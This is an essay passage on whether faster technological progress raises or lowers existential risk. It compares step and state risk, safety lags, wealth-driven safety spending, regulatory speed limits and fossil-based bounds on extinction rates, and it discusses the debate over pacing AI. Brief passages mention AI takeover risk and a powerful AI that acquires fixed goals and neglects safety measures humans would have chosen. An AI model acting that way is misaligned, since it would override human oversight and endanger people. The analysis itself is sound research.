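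Bostrom appears to judge the state risk of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it, according to *Superintelligence 27*, notes from an online reading group on his book. This is a large part of why he considers fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. A large step risk alone doesn't justify that view, because at $\zeta = 1$ the step is equally dangerous whenever it comes. The view also requires that slower progress make the step safer, for instance by leaving more time to prepare.

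### Standing still

Under pure step risk, the safest policy is to stop developing new technology, which reduces the hazard rate to zero apart from natural hazards. Slowing down does not reduce the total risk when $\zeta = 1$. If a hundred draws remain and each carries a 1 percent risk, the total risk is 63 percent whether people make one draw a year or one a century. It falls only if they never make some of the draws.

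Under state risk, if technological progress stops, the hazard rate stays at its present level forever, so catastrophe is certain in the long run. For the present rate, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1 percent a year, an often-quoted figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent within a thousand years and over 99 percent within five thousand.

Returning to an earlier, safer level of technology doesn't avoid this problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924, before nuclear weapons. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but people would then have to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

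A permanent change in the speed of technological progress can decide whether a civilization has any chance of surviving forever. Suppose the hazard rate is $0.1/A$, so that it falls as technology $A$ improves. If $A = t$, where $t$ is the number of years, the integral of the hazard rate from year 1 onward is infinite, and the civilization is certain to end eventually. If $A = t^2$, the integral is 0.1, and the civilization has about a 90 percent chance of surviving forever.

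This depends on the hazard rate eventually falling towards zero. If it doesn't, the total hazard is infinite however fast technology advances, and acceleration only brings the catastrophe closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that the model without policy gives no reason to expect the rate to fall. If technology has so far made the world more dangerous, they write, someone who speeds it up for safety's sake is acting on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They also mention the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted a temporary "time of perils" without defending it. Their own argument that the rate will fall relies on richer societies choosing to pay for more safety.

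The result also doesn't cover the period before safety arrives. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, a reader asked why the graphs ran for hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think in decades. The reader noted that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. Pure state risk can produce this pattern. One example has two stages of technology, with hazard rates of 0.1 and then 0.4 percent a year, followed by permanent safety.

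| | Each stage lasts 100 years | Each stage lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative risk in the first century | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Chance of catastrophe in the first century | 9.5% | 22% |
| Total cumulative risk | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a catastrophe ever happens | 39% | 22% |

Doubling the speed more than doubles the danger for people alive in the first century, because they reach the worse stage sooner, but it nearly halves the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. A rise in catastrophes after progress sped up would therefore not prove that step risk exists.

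### A growing number of people able to cause a catastrophe

Alexey Turchin has worked on a different model, in which technology raises risk by spreading. Shovelain and Turchin begin with a fixed number $n$ of groups that possess a dangerous technology, each with the same small chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance of a catastrophe within $T$ years is then

$$1-(1-p)^{nT}$$

If each of a hundred groups has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the cumulative risk reaches 10 percent after about a century and 95 percent after about 3,000 years.

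The paper then lets the number of groups grow exponentially, as falling prices let more people afford the technology. It suggests that this number could grow faster than the price falls, because wealth in the United States is very unevenly distributed. The paper estimates that halving a price there triples the number of people who can pay it. In its main example, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 1 percent in year 10 to 99 percent in year 20. The paper calls such a period a "dangerous decade" and suggests that one could begin as early as the 2020s.

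The calculation is too pessimistic because it multiplies the latest number of groups by all the years since the start, as if that many groups had existed throughout. The unfinished draft also contains the correct formula, which adds up the risk year by year, next to a note in which one of the authors asks why the shortcut wouldn't do. With the same inputs, the correct formula gives a chance of about 36 percent by year 20. Once the number of groups is growing steadily, the chance rises from 1 to 99 percent in about nine doublings, or eighteen years if the number doubles every two years. At that rate, it rises from 10 to 90 percent in about nine years, so the corrected model still has a dangerous decade, though a milder one.

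In this model, the starting assumptions make little difference to the timing. If each group is ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe, the same danger arrives only three or four doublings later. The conclusion is therefore less sensitive to a guess about $p$, but it depends entirely on exponential growth continuing and nobody building defences. The paper compares the process to the spread of computer viruses, which multiplied a thousandfold during the 1980s and, by its account, reached a million new pieces of malware a day in the 2010s. That example also shows that a dangerous capability can spread to a great many people without causing a catastrophe at the 1 percent level.

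The danger in this model is state risk, since the groups that exist at any moment carry a yearly hazard. Faster spread therefore lowers the risk of a catastrophe before the number of groups reaches any given level. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, the chance of a catastrophe before there are 10,000 groups is about 25 percent if the number doubles every two years, and 13 percent if it doubles every year. Faster spread would help if growth stopped at 10,000 groups, or if controls arrived at that point. If controls arrive on a fixed date instead, faster spread means more groups by then and a higher risk.

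Shovelain and Turchin also consider a version in which the technology grows more dangerous as it spreads. In this version, the risk rises from negligible to near certain within a single doubling. They think smaller catastrophes would probably come first, and one of them might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible. But if the number of groups grew too quickly, many smaller disasters could happen at once and add up to a global one.

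### Hazard rates that rise with consumption

Economists have also tied the hazard rate to wealth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study what happens after AI can do all economically valuable work, when output might grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. In some of their scenarios, extinction is immediate. In others, the hazard rate rises gradually as people grow richer, either with the logarithm of consumption or towards a fixed ceiling.

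When the yearly hazard rises linearly with the logarithm of consumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard starts at zero and each doubling adds 0.1 percentage points.

| | Consumption doubles every 20 years | Consumption doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time to five doublings | 100 years | 15 years |
| Chance of catastrophe by then | 22% | 4% |
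| Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | 22% | 81% |

The fast economy has run less risk by the time it reaches any given level of wealth, but more risk by any given date. Neither economy can survive forever, because its hazard rate never falls, and this is true even if the rate has a ceiling. Once the rate reaches a ceiling of 1 percent a year, a civilization can expect to last about another hundred years, however fast it grows.

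Growiec and Prettner use these scenarios to ask how much a society should pay to avoid extinction, and conclude that even a low risk justifies large spending on AI safety. They chose the shape of the hazard rate for that purpose and did not estimate it from past disasters. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with good policy, the hazard rate instead falls in the long run, because people spend enough of their growing wealth on safety.

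### Why nobody has measured zeta

Nobody has measured $\zeta$, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave its value open in their working paper. No existential catastrophe has happened, so there is nothing to count directly. Lesser catastrophes can be counted, but they are only indirect evidence, and the effect of technology's speed on them is hard to separate from the effect of its level because both have risen at the same time.

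In their formula, the danger of each level of technology varies as a power of technology, $A^{\alpha}$, and the hazard rate is proportional to $A^{\alpha}v^{\zeta}$, where $v$ is the speed of technological change. When technology grows at a steady percentage rate, $v$ is proportional to $A$, so the hazard rate is proportional to $A^{\alpha+\zeta}$. Even from a perfect record of catastrophes, we could then learn only the sum of the two exponents, not their separate values.

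Suppose historians established that the yearly rate of catastrophe had doubled with every doubling of technology. Then $\alpha + \zeta$ would equal 1, but the same record could support opposite policies because it would not determine the two values separately. It would fit both $\alpha = 1$ and $\zeta = 0$, where all risk is state risk and acceleration lowers the total, and $\alpha = -1$ and $\zeta = 2$, where acceleration raises it.

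Telling these cases apart would require comparing societies that have the same level of technology but are advancing at different speeds. For worldwide catastrophes, there is only one society to observe. $\zeta$ may also not have a single value, since it should be near 0 for a nuclear arsenal that sits in its silos and near 1 for a series of unconnected laboratory experiments.

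## Models in which safety measures have to keep up

The case for slower progress depends largely on whether people use the extra time to make new technologies safe. Drafting a law, negotiating a treaty or running a long safety trial takes years, and none of these necessarily speeds up when laboratories invent more. If dangers start to arrive faster but safeguards don't, dangers without safeguards accumulate. This mechanism supports the case for slower progress better than any other, because under some conditions it raises the total risk as well as the yearly risk.

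### The safety lag

The safety lag is the time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of adequate safeguards against it. Little's law, a theorem about queues, says that the average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. The same holds for dangerous technologies that are waiting for safeguards:

$$\text{number open at once} = \text{arrival rate} \times \text{safety lag}$$

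In an example with invented numbers, safeguards arrive 25 years after each dangerous technology. If one such technology arrives every 50 years, an average of 0.5 technologies lack safeguards at any time. If one arrives every 5 years, the average is 5. Each technology carries a catastrophe hazard of 0.1 percent a year until its safeguards arrive, and none afterwards.

| Dangerous technologies | Safety lag | Number open at once | Yearly hazard | Risk per technology | Chance of catastrophe from ten technologies |
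|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 50 years | 25 years | 0.5 | 0.05% | 2.5% | 22% |
| One every 5 years | 25 years | 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 22% |
| One every 5 years | 2.5 years | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| One every 5 years | 50 years | 10 | 1% | 5% | 39% |

If the lag between invention and safeguards stays constant, the faster society has ten times the yearly hazard, but each technology still goes 25 years without safeguards and carries a 2.5 percent risk. The total risk for ten technologies is the same, but the faster society faces it over about 50 years instead of 500. If safeguards speed up as much as inventions do, the faster society is much safer. Speed raises the total only if the lag gets longer or if the dangers make one another worse.

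A longer lag is likely when the same people have to deal with every danger. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and handling times are random, the average lag is $1/(\mu - \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the number of technologies that arrive per year and $\mu$ is the number that institutions can handle per year. Suppose they can handle one every four years. The average lag is 4.3 years if a technology arrives every 50 years, and 20 years if one arrives every 5 years, even though the institutions can still handle them slightly faster than they arrive. If one arrives every 4 years or more often, the backlog grows without limit.

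Hiring more people would shorten the queue, but some safety work may be hard to divide. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, one reader cites two such arguments about AI. Wei Dai argues that a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one and gets less effort, so slower growth leaves more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on an unsafe system is easier to divide among many people than work on a safe one. Another reader replies that the resources people devote to safety matter more than the years available, and that a poor and reckless society would waste the extra time.

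When dangers interact, faster technological change raises the total risk even if the lag stays the same. A tool for designing viruses, for example, is more dangerous while nobody controls the machines that can make them. If technology advances ten times faster, ten times as many technologies are open at once, which makes about a hundred times as many such pairs. Society is exposed to them for a tenth as long, so this part of the total risk grows about tenfold.

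### When safety improves by the calendar

In the example so far, each new technology starts its own clock. Safeguards might instead improve at a pace that has nothing to do with technology, as when courts and international bodies slowly gain experience. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case of this kind, in which the hazard rate at time $t$ is

$$h = A\,(1+t)^{-2}$$

Technology $A$ makes the world more dangerous, and the second factor stands for policies and tools that make it safer by a fixed timetable. If technology grows as $A = (1+t)^k$, the cumulative risk over the whole future is

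$$H = \int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt = \frac{1}{1-k} \quad\text{for } k<1$$

For $k$ of 1 or more, the integral is infinite, so faster growth can make catastrophe certain when survival would otherwise be possible. The formula's starting hazard is unrealistically high, so the next table multiplies the hazard by 0.1.

| $k$ | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Chance that a catastrophe ever happens |
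|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 63% |
| 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 100% |

Even at $k = 1.5$, the hazard rate falls every year, but too slowly to keep its total over all time finite. People in that world would see steady improvement and could easily conclude, wrongly, that safety measures were improving fast enough.

This example overstates the danger of growth. Economies usually grow by a percentage each year, and no safety measure that improves as a power of time can keep up with that forever. If technology grew by 2 percent a year, the hazard would fall for about a century and then rise without end. Halving the growth rate to 1 percent would delay the rise by a century, which would postpone the catastrophe but not prevent it.

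Safety has a better chance of keeping up with technology if it also improves by a percentage each year. Suppose the annual hazard is $h_0$ today, grows at rate $g$ because of technology and shrinks at rate $s$ because of safety. The hazard added up over all future years is then $h_0/(s-g)$, as long as $s$ is greater than $g$. If $h_0$ is 0.1 percent, $s$ is 3 percent and $g$ is 2 percent, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 9.5 percent. That chance rises to 18 percent if $g$ is 2.5 percent, and catastrophe is certain if $g$ is 3 percent. A modest slowdown in technology can therefore reduce the risk a great deal, provided that safety doesn't slow down too.

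*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), an economic study of whether faster science is desirable, gives an example. A philanthropist's grants make scientific institutions more effective, so the discoveries that allow terrorists to engineer viruses arrive sooner. The best defence may come from AI, which companies develop largely outside those institutions and on their own schedule. In that case, the grants would lengthen the period in which the weapon exists without the defence.

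### When richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner get the opposite result when safety depends on wealth. In their main model, a planner decides at every moment how much potential consumption to give up for safety. Let $A$ be the most that people could consume and $x$ the share that they actually consume. The hazard rate is

$$h = \bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\ \beta>1$$

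where $\bar\delta$ is a constant. Better technology raises the danger at any given $x$, and a lower $x$ reduces it. Because $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$, a society can always become safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

The planner gives up consumption for safety as long as the added safety is worth more than the consumption lost. As people grow richer, an extra unit of consumption adds less to their welfare, while the future that a catastrophe would destroy becomes more valuable. In a poor society, no sacrifice is worthwhile, so $x$ stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to cut $x$ and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after the similar pattern that Simon Kuznets proposed for inequality.

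Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the exponent $\gamma$ measures. At $\gamma = 1$, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Long-run survival is possible only if $\gamma$ is above 1, which means each doubling adds less than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

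In their simulation, the first year represents 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard reaches 0.1 percent a year today, peaks a little below 0.2 percent about 25 years from now, and then slowly declines. The chance of long-run survival from today onward is about 65 percent. A sudden leap in technology equal to ten years of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

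Neither figure is a forecast. The present hazard is Stern's, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the other values partly to make the graph easy to read. The 0.7 points come from skipping ten years at a hazard slightly above 0.1 percent. The simulation also implies heavy sacrifices. In the long run, the share of potential consumption that people consume halves about every 58 years, so two centuries after the peak they would be consuming less than a tenth of what they could, though their consumption would still grow by about 0.8 percent a year.

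The two models give opposite results for slow growth. If safety improves simply with time, survival is possible only if technology grows more slowly than $t^1$. If safety depends on wealth, the simulation's values imply that survival is possible only if technology grows faster than $t^5$, because otherwise people don't become rich soon enough to buy the safety they need. Whether faster growth is dangerous therefore depends on what makes safety improve.

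Good policy can also reduce the danger from each new advance. With the simulation's values for $\beta$ and $\gamma$, once people have started making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as the exponent $\zeta$ is below 5, instead of below 1. The limit is higher because one sacrifice can protect against several dangerous experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater, which can detect a pathogen from any laboratory, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself.

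Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper called the trade-off between growth and survival "typically illusory". They limit that claim in their December 2025 rewrite, in which there is a safest growth rate. Below this rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less cumulative risk, but above it people have to choose between the two.

Some evidence suggests that rich countries spend more on safety as they grow. Clancy lists a rising share of research devoted to health, a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules, and more research on alternative energy. Much of this protects the people who pay for it, so it is a poor guide to spending to prevent worldwide catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about 100 million dollars specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020,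 or roughly one dollar in every million of world output. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out regulatory costs and spending that also serves other purposes.

In expert forecasts, annual risk also rises and then falls. Clancy reports median answers from a tournament in which 170 people debated and forecast long-run risks. One question was about a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The subject experts gave it a 1.2 percent chance by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Those answers imply a risk of 0.36 percent a year between 2030 and 2050 and only 0.05 percent a year after that. However, the risk they gave for ordinary pathogens also falls, from 0.21 to 0.07 percent a year, so the decline may reflect how people answer questions about distant dates. The generalist forecasters, whom the organizers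 chose for their past accuracy, gave an almost constant rate of 0.05 to 0.06 percent a year for engineered pathogens after 2030.

### Rivalry and late safeguards

In a reply that a commenter quotes in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, writes that treating safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argues that if the world decided together how much to spend on fighting nuclear wars, it would spend nothing and there would be no nuclear arsenals. Governments would also have responded to SARS, an earlier coronavirus, by investing enough to stop COVID-19. But even the largest country bears only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, and politicians care more about their terms in office. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and Shulman thinks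 they will do so however rich they become.

To see how much poor coordination matters, suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries. Each causes a twentieth of the danger and counts only its own losses, so it values its safety measures at a twentieth of their benefit to the world. A rough calculation using the simulation's other values puts the peak of the hazard more than a century later and about nine times as high. The chance of long-run survival falls from 65 percent to about 2 percent. Faster growth would still help slightly, because the hazard still depends on the level of technology, not on how fast it advances.

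Rivalry is a more serious problem for that claim, because wealth also pays for weapons and races. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that giving each competing firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner but can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy. They write that slowing down lowers the cumulative risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future.

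David Thorstad, the critic of the "time of perils" idea, raised a different objection to Aschenbrenner's first draft. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he considers the rise-and-fall model the best argument for a temporary period of danger. But the draft linked risk to how much people consume, while the worst risks plausibly come from technology itself and would remain if people consumed less. In the 2024 model, the hazard rises directly with technology, which partly resolves this objection. The model still assumes that people can always reduce the danger by giving up enough consumption, which may not be true of a weapon that anyone can build.

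Safety measures may also come too late. The benefits of the rise-and-fall curve build up over centuries, and a participant in the discussion of the draft conceded that they never arrive if AI settles the outcome within the next 50 to 100 years. Growiec and Prettner describe one way safety could come too late. If powerful AI acquires fixed goals before anyone realizes that growing consumption raises the risk of extinction, it may underestimate that risk and never take the measures that a rich human society would have chosen.

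### Speed limits and unknown safety productivity

A regulator could try to hold technology back until safeguards catch up. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what form such a rule should take when nobody yet knows whether a technology is good or harmful. People can learn about the technology by expanding its use, which is risky because expansion is irreversible, or by waiting for evidence to emerge, which delays the benefits. The company in charge of the technology may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more than its share from success.

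Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that guarantees society the highest welfare in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however selfish it is. They prove that this rule is a cap on how far the technology may expand by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level of expansion it would choose itself. This stops the company from going too fast. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it usually does so because it has learned, or expects to learn, something worrying. Its caution also benefits society, which cares more about the harm than the company does.

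In an extension of the model, a harmful technology can become harmless over time as people develop laws, vaccines or other safeguards. Wide use of the technology never speeds this up and may slow it down. A speed limit is still the best rule, and waiting now has the extra benefit of giving people time to reduce the harm. The theorem doesn't determine how strict the limit should be. If the regulator is confident that the technology is good, the limit may be too high to slow anyone down. The model also has only one company, so no rival can overtake it.

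Gan represents such a rival with a deadline and asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its AI and doing safety research. Safety knowledge $S$ multiplies every later hazard by $e^{-S}$. The regulator promises that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed about 5 percent a month and that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late.

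At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, so the deadline allows 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI system would carry about 57 times the permitted hazard, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If the laboratory did nothing else, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the same work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the deadline and the hazard limit.

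Gan proposes that the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research for a year, leaving its AI as it is, and then follow its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

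An early pause works so well because three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario falls in the last three months. Waiting a month is worthwhile if the research done in that month removes more future hazard than people face while they wait. Gan traces this condition to Binder (2021) and to a 2026 model by Bostrom. At the start, a month of safety research at its usual level removes about 0.11 of cumulative risk, while the wait adds only 0.002. Just before the end, a month's wait would add almost 0.6 and protect against very little. However, research may become more productive as AI improves, and Gan takes from Bostrom the idea that this can make a later pause worth more.

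The inputs to these calculations are judgements, not measurements. The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the year's lead over a rival all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the same example, the risk is 40 percent if outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan treats that 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. The model therefore assumes that a year's delay greatly reduces the danger, so its results are not evidence that it does. Gan notes that other forecasters give much lower risks, including 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Lower starting risks would not change the productivity needed if the regulator lowered the monthly limit in proportion.

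### The dispute over pacing AI

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in a 2025 Forethought paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion that AI could bring a century's worth of technological change within a decade. At ten times the old pace, a safeguard that takes 25 years to build would arrive after 250 years' worth of change. AI might speed up the research behind such a safeguard, but it is less likely to speed up elections, treaty negotiations or trials that have to follow people for years.

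Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower growth in AI's capabilities in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, Amodei thinks this could give researchers another year or two to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend, understand how they work inside, and test them. He also argues that today's AI has made this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a short delay could now achieve much of what once would have taken a long one, but nobody has measured how much an extra month of research reduces the danger.

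The AI Futures Project has proposed several ways to slow AI development. One is a temporary halt to improvements. Another would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. A third would require laboratories to do their AI research with models that are nine months old. A fourth would cap the existential risk from each company at a level such as 1 percent a month. This cap would require assessors who can estimate that risk, and for now they would have to rely on judgement.

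Opponents of slowing down often rely on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper. *AI acceleration*, an early 2025 article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years means less exposure than taking them in twenty. It adds that rich and inventive societies can deal with problems as they arise, and concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. The first point holds only if each step is as safe at the faster pace, which advocates of pacing deny. The 2024 paper also doesn't support the conclusion about AI. Its result concerns speeding up all technologies together, including safeguards, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

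Aschenbrenner has argued for both growth and caution. A post announcing his popular article *The Risks of Stagnation* says that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety. According to Faster, Please!, his later essay on AI warns that an international race during very rapid AI progress would create extreme risks. The two positions are compatible if general economic growth makes people safer but sudden progress in one dangerous field leaves them no time to respond.

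Other critics doubt that slowing down would achieve much. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, Trammell guessed that most of today's existential risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. If the present risk were 1 percent a century, he suggested, halting growth might lower it only to about 0.8 percent. But his guess covers only the risk at that moment, and a halt would also prevent future dangers. The personal blog post *against doom and pause ai* describes AI as a fairly normal branch of engineering and predicts that campaigns for a moratorium will get in the way of more ordinary safety measures. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that society's other problems would continue to change if technology were frozen, but says this doesn't settle whether to stop, since people have to weigh the risks of stopping against those of going on.

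Clancy recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could hold back dangerous technologies. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to separate, and that attempts to keep a technology secret succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy answers that a few years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform defence. By the same reasoning, delaying a weapon by five years when its defence is 25 years away would cut the time people are exposed to it without a defence by a fifth, provided that the defence still arrives on time.

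How much caution makes sense also depends on whose forecasts people believe. Clancy estimates that the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers of engineered pandemics as long as those dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality and cannot end civilization. The tournament's forecasts are well below that level. The answer is much less clear once extinction is possible, because the subject experts' estimates of yearly extinction risk are about 140 times those of the generalist forecasters. With the experts' estimates, in one version of Clancy's model, it is better not to speed up science if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the generalists' estimates, which make that threshold vastly higher.

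## Survival records: natural hazards and new technologies compared

The forecasters in Clancy's tournament had no past extinctions to go by, which helps explain why their answers about extinction differed so much. For natural hazards, our survival record is better evidence than opinion. Humans have lived with asteroids, eruptions and diseases for at least 200,000 years without dying out, so the yearly chance that one of these kills everyone must be small. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years, so our survival since then is much weaker evidence that the yearly risk from them is small.

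### How long survival limits natural risk

One way to estimate natural extinction risk is to list the hazards and add up their probabilities, but nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked from the length of human survival instead. This covers every natural hazard at once, including those nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant extinction rate $\mu$, so that the chance of surviving at least $t$ years is

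$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

They then asked how well each possible extinction rate fits humans' survival so far. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, humans would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 100 million a year, they would almost certainly have lasted that long. A rate's relative likelihood is the chance of lasting 200,000 years at that rate, divided by the chance at 1 in 100 million a year. A relative likelihood of one in ten makes a rate doubtful, and one in a million makes it practically impossible.

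| Record of survival | Years | Yearly risk at a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 | Yearly risk at a relative likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, from older Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Since the split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

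The true risk is probably below the figures in the third column and almost certainly below those in the fourth. If the rate varied, these bounds apply to its average.

The bound of 1 in 870,000 is the easiest to doubt, and 1 in 87,000 is the safer figure for the human species. The first figure is for the genus *Homo*, and a genus survives as long as any one of its species does. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. *Homo habilis*, for example, lasted about 700,000 years. The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. This rate is above the bound for the genus but far below the bounds for modern humans alone.

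Geological evidence supports similar conclusions. An asteroid at least 5 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material are more frequent, happening about every 17,000 years by a recent estimate, but they evidently don't wipe out humanity very often, if they can do so at all. The largest eruption of the past two million years took place 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

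All of this concerns extinction. It doesn't limit lesser catastrophes, which on Steinhardt's count are thousands of times more common.

### Could only survivors have asked?

Only a species that has survived long enough to invent science can date fossils. If inventing science always takes a very long time, scientists will always find a long record of survival behind them, even if their world was so dangerous that only one species in a million would have lasted that long.

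Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this worry with four models of how long a species takes to produce observers, meaning individuals able to study its past. In the simplest model, observers appear through a single chance event that is equally likely every year. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, the bound of 1 in 87,000 weakens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

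The correction is small because a high extinction rate also affects when scientists appear. Suppose humans typically died out after 1,000 years. A few populations would still produce scientists, but nearly all of those populations would do so early, and their scientists would find a survival record of about 1,000 years. Even those scientists would find a record of 200,000 years very surprising.

This reasoning fails if observers cannot appear early. In the most extreme model, they need a fixed time $\tau$, and the likelihood becomes

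$$e^{-\mu(t-\tau)}$$

so that only the years after $\tau$ count as evidence. If science could not possibly have arisen in the first 195,000 years, just 5,000 years of the record remain, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 weakens to about 1 in 2,200. Two of the other models come close to this result when their settings make an early start almost impossible.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such settings implausible. They note that modern behaviour such as making art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, whereas parts of Africa have evidence of art and advanced tools from as early as 164,000 years ago. This shows that some steps could come early, but not that science could have, since every society with science had farming first. The fossil record of other mammals is better evidence, because our ability to study it doesn't depend on how long those species lasted,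 and it is consistent with the bounds for modern humans.

### The same calculation for nuclear weapons

To compare old and new hazards fairly, one should use the same standard of proof for both. A common choice is 95 percent confidence, which rules out any rate that would have made survival less than 5 percent likely. After $t$ years without the event, the highest rate left standing is

$$\mu_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

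| Hazard | Years survived | Highest yearly risk not ruled out | Chance of extinction within a century at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural hazards together | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 0.15% |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | 3.6% | 98% |
| A technology ten years old | 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |

The bound for nuclear weapons is about 2,500 times as loose as the one for natural hazards. It is consistent with nearly every view about the coming century, from no danger to near-certain extinction.

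The 3.6 percent bound for nuclear weapons reflects the length of the record, not the nature of the weapons. The microwave oven dates from about the same time as the atomic bomb, so 81 years without it causing human extinction give the same bound. People worry about the bomb and not the oven because they know how each one works. A new technology always has a short record, so its bound is always loose, and treating that bound as an estimate of the risk makes every new invention look very dangerous.

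Waiting for a longer record would not help much either. People would have to survive for about 3,000 years to show with 95 percent confidence that the nuclear hazard is below 0.1 percent a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner borrowed from Stern. The weapons, the governments that own them and the warning systems would all have changed many times by then, so the record would not describe the hazard from any one combination of them.

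Even the record of surviving natural hazards is short when measured by economic growth instead of years. World output doubled only about eight and a half times in the 200,000 years before industrialization, so surviving that period rules out only a risk above 30 percent per doubling.

Step 4 of the argument, that new risks shouldn't be judged by old base rates, is therefore partly right. We can't apply the very low natural rate to technologies that didn't exist during that record of survival. But this doesn't mean the rate for those technologies is high. To show that, we would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how a technology could kill people or a record of smaller accidents.

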